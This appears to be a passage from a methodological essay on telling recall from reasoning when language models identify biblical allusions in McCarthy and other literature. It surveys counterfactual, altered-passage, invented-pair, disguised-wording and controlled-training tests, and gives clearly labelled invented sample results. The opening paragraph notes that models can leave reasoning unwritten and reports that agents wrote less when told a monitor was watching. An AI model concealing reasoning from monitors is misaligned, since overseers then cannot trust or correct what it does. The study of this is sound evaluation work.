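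Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning. The institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting particular content, but it tested only models that were instructed to do so, and they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. A planted-echo test doesn't instruct the model to hide a comparison, so deliberate omission is a smaller worry than reasoning the model does without writing it down. The tester should still avoid saying that anyone will read the reasoning, because 凤凰网 reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching.

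If a model correctly describes a change, that is good evidence that it compared the texts, but failing to describe one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### Whether recognising a source counts as analysis

Cameron in effect treats source recognition as a form of analysis, and there is a reasonable case for this, since human readers can't recognise an allusion to a book they don't know either. In an early Greek example he mentions, Poseidon complains in the *Iliad* that the fame of the Greeks' new wall will spread as far as the dawn. The poet Mimnermus reworked the phrase to describe how briefly youth lasts, only as long as the sun spreads over the earth. Anyone who doesn't remember Homer will miss the reversal, so it would be odd to penalise a model for remembering the *Iliad*.

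Recognising an echo also takes some skill when the writer has changed the words. A model that identifies 2 Samuel 14:14 from "Nor a man neither, once he's spilt" has done more than repeat a stored sentence. Someone searching hundreds of novels may only need the model to find the verse, because a scholar can interpret the echo. Cameron writes that his wider programme needs the model's behaviour to be predictable enough that users can allow for its errors, but doesn't need its internal workings to be transparent.

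On the stricter view, naming an allusion's source is only a small part of what critics do when they analyse it. Plain word matching found the right verse for every quotation in the Blixen study, and nobody would call that analysis, so a language model that identifies the source of a near-quotation should not be credited with analysis either.

Nwadike and colleagues offer some support for this distinction by quoting John Locke, who kept the word "reasoning" for cases where the mind can't connect two ideas by "immediate comparison" and has to search for others in between. By that definition, recognition at a glance isn't reasoning. They also argue that a single pass through a network of fixed depth can't carry out a search of unlimited length, so evaluators should examine the steps a model writes out. That limit may not matter much here, because relating one short passage to one verse needs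 only a short search, and Astra's results show that a model can do a good deal without writing any steps.

The two positions differ more over what to call models' behaviour than over the behaviour itself. People on both sides can accept that a model needs to know the source, and that naming a verse is different from explaining its use. Recognition is enough to show that a model can find echoes of books it has memorised, but not that it can interpret those echoes or find echoes of a little-read book supplied with the passage.

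It's clearer to report recognition and interpretation separately, because calling recognition "analysis" hides the difference and may lead readers to expect interpretation. Treating recognition as contamination would also be a mistake, because any well-prepared reader would know the KJV too. However, a model that knows a critic's reading of the passage already has the answer.

### Wording the conclusion

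The following statements use invented results, except for the last. They show how much a tester could reasonably claim.

For a strong result, with similarly overt echoes in the real and new passages:

The model named the planted verse in 68 of 76 new passages (89%) and the documented verse in 69 of 76 real ones (91%). It claimed a source for 2 of 72 null passages and named a verse for 4 of 72 decoys. In 31 of the 38 new passages that reversed a verse's meaning, it also explained the reversal correctly. The model can find echoes of the King James Bible without commentary on the passage, and any help from such commentary was too small for this test to detect. These results apply to sources that the model has memorised.

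It is safer to say that any difference between the two hit rates is too small for this test to detect than to say there is none. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in favour of the new passages to 11 points in favour of the real ones.

For a mixed result, with the same passages and a similar number of false claims:

The model named the planted verse in 53 of 76 new passages (70%) and the documented verse in 69 of 76 real ones (91%). It can find echoes in passages that have no commentary, but recalled scholarship may explain part of its higher score on the real ones. The 70% is the better guide to how it would do on texts nobody has written about. It correctly explained 9 of the 38 reversals, so most of its hits are evidence only that it recognised the source.

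If the model found the unattested echoes as often as the attested ones, the tester should look for another reason for the gap, such as the model's memory of the novels.

A result can also be weak because the test was small and easy, even if the scores were perfect. This wording would suit the McCarthy experiment:

Three models named the biblical source of all four planted echoes, in one case only after a change of prompt. The passages were new, so the models could not have recalled commentary on them. The echoes came from famous verses, and four echoes are too few to estimate how often the models would find others. Two models described how one passage had changed its source, which suggests that they compared the two texts. The other correct answers could all have come from recognising the source.

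## Other tests that separate recall from reasoning

A planted-echo test can leave doubts that more pastiche won't settle. For example, a model that finds every planted echo may still repeat critics when it reads a famous novel, or may recognise the wording of the King James Version without comparing the texts. Researchers designed most of the tests below for riddles, facts or language puzzles, so the literary versions are proposals.

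### Counterfactual tasks

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to change a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on normal and changed ("counterfactual") versions of 11 tasks. In one counterfactual version, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal when the starting positions of the knights and bishops were swapped.

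The models usually beat chance on the changed tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. They did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because 8 and 16 are more common in training data. Models that did well on the original tasks tended to do well on the changed ones, so Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

They also checked separately that each model understood the changed rule, for example by asking for the number after a given one in base 9. Without this check, a wrong answer could simply mean that the model had ignored the instruction. They admit that a changed task can be harder than the original. For example, a musician asked for a note in a transposed melody may first recall the melody in its usual key and then convert the note. A literary test has the same problem if rewriting a passage makes its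 echo subtler.

### Altering a familiar passage

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to 30 riddles from the internet. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick to find. Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times each, and 100 people answered six each.

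On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. This table shows four of the nine models:

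| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Models that could complete more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 across all nine models. This could partly be because stronger models are better at both memorising and solving riddles. The results for individual riddles are better evidence of recall. When a model's completion of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

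However, a model that has memorised a text can still detect changes to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell by only 10 points on the altered versions, while Opus's fell by 63.

A literary tester could alter a famous passage so that it echoes a different verse. Take "the breath of God was his breath yet", the line from *The Road* that Robert Alter connects to Genesis 2:7. It could become:

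> The voice of God was in the trees yet and the boy hid from it.

The altered line reworks Genesis 3:8, where Adam and Eve hear God's voice in the garden and hide among the trees. If a model still names Genesis 2:7, it is probably repeating the established reading of McCarthy's line, whereas an answer of Genesis 3:8 reflects the new words. The tester should also accept an answer that identifies the line from *The Road* and explains how it has changed. A separate pastiche that echoes Genesis 3:8 without resembling McCarthy's line would show whether the model can identify that verse at all.

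Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores on altered riddles. But turning reasoning off can help reveal memory. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made models answer mathematics problems immediately, then compared the results with those on versions with new numbers and wording. A model that had trained on the originals could often still answer them without working through them, but did much worse on the new versions. This method also detected training on paraphrased problems, which completion tests tend to miss.

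A tester could similarly turn reasoning off and ask for only the verse, for both the real line and the altered one. If the model could name the right verse for the real line without reasoning but needed reasoning for the altered one, that would suggest it recalled the old echo and worked out the new one. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

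### Pairing real texts with invented ones

Even if a model reads an altered passage correctly, its training on the Bible and centuries of commentary may help it explain the echo. The invented rules about wells and ropes were one way to remove that help, but they made it hard to match the real and invented echoes in difficulty.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, matched the two sets much more closely. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented versions of every article by replacing its names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version consistent. For example, if an article listed 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

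The models had the relevant article in front of them in both conditions. All nine did better on the real articles:

| Model | Real articles | Invented articles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
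| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 2.8 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. They were wider, from 6.5 to 8.1 points, on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the invented details. On these questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers about the invented articles matched the answer for the real article. The models therefore benefited from familiar subjects but rarely just repeated a remembered fact.

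Gu and colleagues found no such advantage in *SynthWorlds* when models had the documents they needed. Mixing real and invented details may also matter. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of an article's details, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. They attribute this to conflicts between the article and what the models had memorised. An invented verse should therefore not include real names such as King David.

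The line from *Stella Maris* that ranks mathematics above language and art, as Paul ranks charity above faith and hope, shows how to build a literary pair. An invented source and passage could keep this pattern:

> **Source:** The flood left the town its boat, its net and its bell, and the bell was worth the other two.
>
> **Passage:** Whiskey, cards, horses, he said. And horses I take it are worth the other two.

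The tester shows the model each pair and asks what the passage puts in place of the source's most valued item. The answer is mathematics for the real pair and horses for the invented one. Replacing only Paul's three nouns would not be enough, because the model could still recognise the verse from "the greatest of these".

If a model does as well on many invented pairs as on real ones, it can compare two texts without having learned either. If it does better on the real ones, its memory of the Bible or McCarthy is probably helping, provided readers find both sets equally clear. The tester should also count how often the model's explanation of an invented pair mentions charity or another detail from the real pair.

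Matching texts this closely takes time. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules for *MemoReason*, but human reviewers changed almost half of the questions and answers and spent about 200 hours on the 100 articles.

### Disguising the wording

Another way to stop a model from recognising a source is to change only its surface. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives translated examples from an unfamiliar language, and the solver works out the rules from them. A model that already knows the language can skip that work. For instance, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzle.

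They therefore swapped the letters in each puzzle while keeping the patterns that solvers need. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. The researchers could exchange one pair of vowels for another but couldn't split a pair, because that would break the rule. With up to six disguised versions of each puzzle, the test had 6,995 questions.

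The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, but none scored above 48% on the disguised ones. Scores also dropped on then-unpublished puzzles from the 2025 competition, so memory of published puzzles can't explain the whole drop. The strange spelling may explain part of it, since people did 5.7% worse on the disguised versions in a trial with 172 participants and six fairly easy puzzles. Khouja and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, so newer ones may score higher.

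In a literary version, the tester could replace the main words of 2 Samuel 14:14 and of its inverted echo with the same nonsense words:

> **Source:** For we must needs plome, and are as blick sorn on the dreth, which cannot be tarved up again.
>
> **Passage:** The old man spread his shirt on the dreth where the blick had sorn and tarved it up again.

A model can still notice that the old man does what the source says is impossible. The tester could also make it choose a source by showing it ten disguised verses, several of which contain "blick" or "dreth". The tester should first show the model each verse alone and ask where it comes from. A model that recognises "we must needs" and "up again" could still recall the original, so the tester would have to disguise more of the wording.

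Replacing words with nonsense such as "blick" removes much of what makes an echo worth interpreting, like the suggestion of waste and death in water spilt on dry ground. Success would show that a model can compare how two texts are built, but not that it understands the effect. Human readers should also try the original and disguised versions, to show how much harder the nonsense words make the task.

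### Adding commentary to one model's training

The most direct way to check whether a planted-echo test can detect recalled scholarship is to control the model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of open models on almost identical data. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

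The inserted material included passages from popular and unpopular old books, Wikipedia articles, paraphrased sentences, biographies, court cases, chats and test questions. One test set was about understanding metaphors, but none of the material was literary commentary. The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each example, from zero to 256, which let them measure the effect of each level of repetition.

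The existing Hubble models can't validate a planted-echo test, but a tester could use the same method to train a new pair. The tester would write pastiche passages with planted echoes and divide them at random into three groups:

- For the **attested** group, the inserted text includes both the passages and critical notes that identify their echoes.
- For the **unattested** group, it includes the passages but no notes.
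- For the **synthetic** group, it includes neither.

After training, both models would take the planted-echo test. The scores here are invented:

| Model | Attested | Unattested | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the inserted text | 70% | 44% | 41% |
| Trained without it | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Gain from the inserted text** | 30 points | 4 points | 1 point |

The notes add 26 points, the difference between the gains for the attested and unattested groups. Familiarity with the passages adds another 3. The remaining 1-point gain, on passages neither model had seen, could come from general practice in connecting fiction to the Bible.

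Someone testing a commercial model would see only the equivalent of the top row, where the attested score is 29 points above the synthetic one. Here the notes cause most of that difference, so the difference would be a good guide to recalled scholarship. If the trained model had learned the notes but showed no difference, the test would be failing to detect recall.

The Hubble results suggest two precautions. The tester should insert the notes at several levels of repetition, because the same number of copies left a weaker memory in the models that trained on more text. The notes should also appear throughout training, because when the researchers inserted material only during the first quarter, the final model didn't retain it.

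The commentary should also appear in many different wordings, as real criticism does. Wei and colleagues found that models could recall biographical details after training on paraphrases, but not the answers to paraphrased examination questions, so it's uncertain how much paraphrased commentary would help a model with a literary passage.

Small models may also be too weak for the test. Fanar-1-9B, which is similar in size to the larger Hubble models, could rarely identify verses of the Quran. The tester could give a small model ten verses and see which one it assigns the highest probability, rather than asking it to name a verse.

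A cheaper alternative is to use an existing model whose training data is public. For *Critical Confabulation* (2025), Sui, Duede and colleagues wanted to test models on little-known Black history, so they searched OLMo 2's training data for every sentence in an archive of 20,686 documents and excluded the 21% of documents with at least 100 matches. A tester could likewise search for commentary on each McCarthy passage, then compare the model's answers on passages where the search found commentary with its answers on the rest. A limit of 100 matches would be far too high here, because one sentence from a critic can reveal the answer.

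### Works older than the supposed source

All these tests use texts written or changed for the purpose. The two checks Cameron proposed but did not run use real literature instead. The first looks for false echoes in books older than their supposed source.

One could try this with a phrase from McCarthy's *The Crossing*. When Billy Parham passes five horsemen in the dark, McCarthy writes of "the straitness of the way". Cameron traces this to Matthew 7:14, "strait is the gate, and narrow is the way". André Gide took the title of his novel *Strait Is the Gate* (1909) from the same verse, and McCarthy owned at least one biographical work on Gide, so a model could plausibly name Gide as the source instead.

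To measure how often it would make that connection by mistake, the tester could:

1. Collect 100 passages from before 1909 that mention a strait gate or a narrow way, and 100 from after it.
2. Remove the titles, authors and dates.
3. Show the model each passage with the relevant part of Gide's novel, and ask whether the passage reworks it.

John Bunyan quotes Matthew's verse in *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678), and he can't have taken it from Gide. A model would probably recognise Bunyan and work out the dates, so little-known sermons and novels would make better test passages. Suppose the model connects 18 passages from before Gide and 30 later ones to him. All 18 of the earlier connections are false, and a similar number of the 30 could be false for the same reason.

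Unlike null pastiche, these passages don't need a panel of readers to confirm that they contain no echo of Gide, because their dates rule it out. They can still echo other sources, such as Matthew, and a model that identifies such an echo would be correct.

The KJV is hard to use for this check because its translators kept much of the wording of earlier English Bibles. In Shakespeare's *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, from the 1590s, Bottom garbles 1 Corinthians 2:9 when he says that "the eye of man hath not heard". A model that cites Corinthians has found a real allusion, even though the KJV did not yet exist. The tester should count a citation as a false positive only if the claimed echo depends on wording that was new in the KJV.

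### Authors who recorded their reading

Cameron also proposes using authors whose notebooks record what they read. He cites John Livingston Lowes's *The Road to Xanadu* (1927), a study of Coleridge's reading, and Michael Lynn Crews's 2017 guide to McCarthy's influences. Crews worked from the annotated books in McCarthy's library and found strong evidence that more than a hundred works had directly influenced McCarthy.

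Such records could help decide whether the phrase in *The Crossing* comes from Matthew or Gide. Owning a book about Gide shows only that McCarthy could have known the novel's title. A note of the title beside a draft of the scene with the horsemen would be much stronger evidence for Gide. If the note instead quoted Matthew 7:14, the tester would count Matthew as the right answer and Gide as a plausible mistake.

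A full test would need many such borrowings. The tester would list the borrowings that the notes confirm, show the model the finished passages without the notes, and count how many sources the model names. This avoids the selection bias in Cameron's experiment, because a notebook may record borrowings that neither critics nor models would have noticed.

A famous notebook such as Coleridge's is less useful for detecting recall, because scholars have discussed his reading for about a century and a model may have learned his sources from them. Unpublished notes would be better, and the tester should keep them off the web until the test is over. No notebook is complete, so if a model names a source that the notes don't mention, the tester should treat the answer as unconfirmed.

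### Choosing a second test

| Doubt | Test to add | Result that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model may be repeating critics when it reads a famous passage. | Change the passage so that it echoes a different verse. | The model still names the old verse. |
| Its knowledge of the Bible may be helping it to explain echoes. | Pair real sources and passages with matching invented ones. | It explains the invented pairs less well. |
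| It may only be recognising the wording of the KJV. | Disguise the source and the passage with the same nonsense words. | It can still find the source and explain what has changed. |
| The planted-echo test may not be able to detect recall. | Train two models, one with added commentary. | The model with the commentary does better on the passages it covers. |
| The model may be inventing sources for real literature. | Use works that are older than the supposed source. | It claims echoes that the dates make impossible. |
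| Critics or models may have chosen only the easier echoes. | Use borrowings from an author's unpublished notes. | It finds fewer of them than of the echoes that critics noticed. |

For most testers, altering famous passages is the best place to start, because it needs only a few new sentences and uses the same models and prompt. Training two models costs far more and best suits a research group that wants to validate the method for others.
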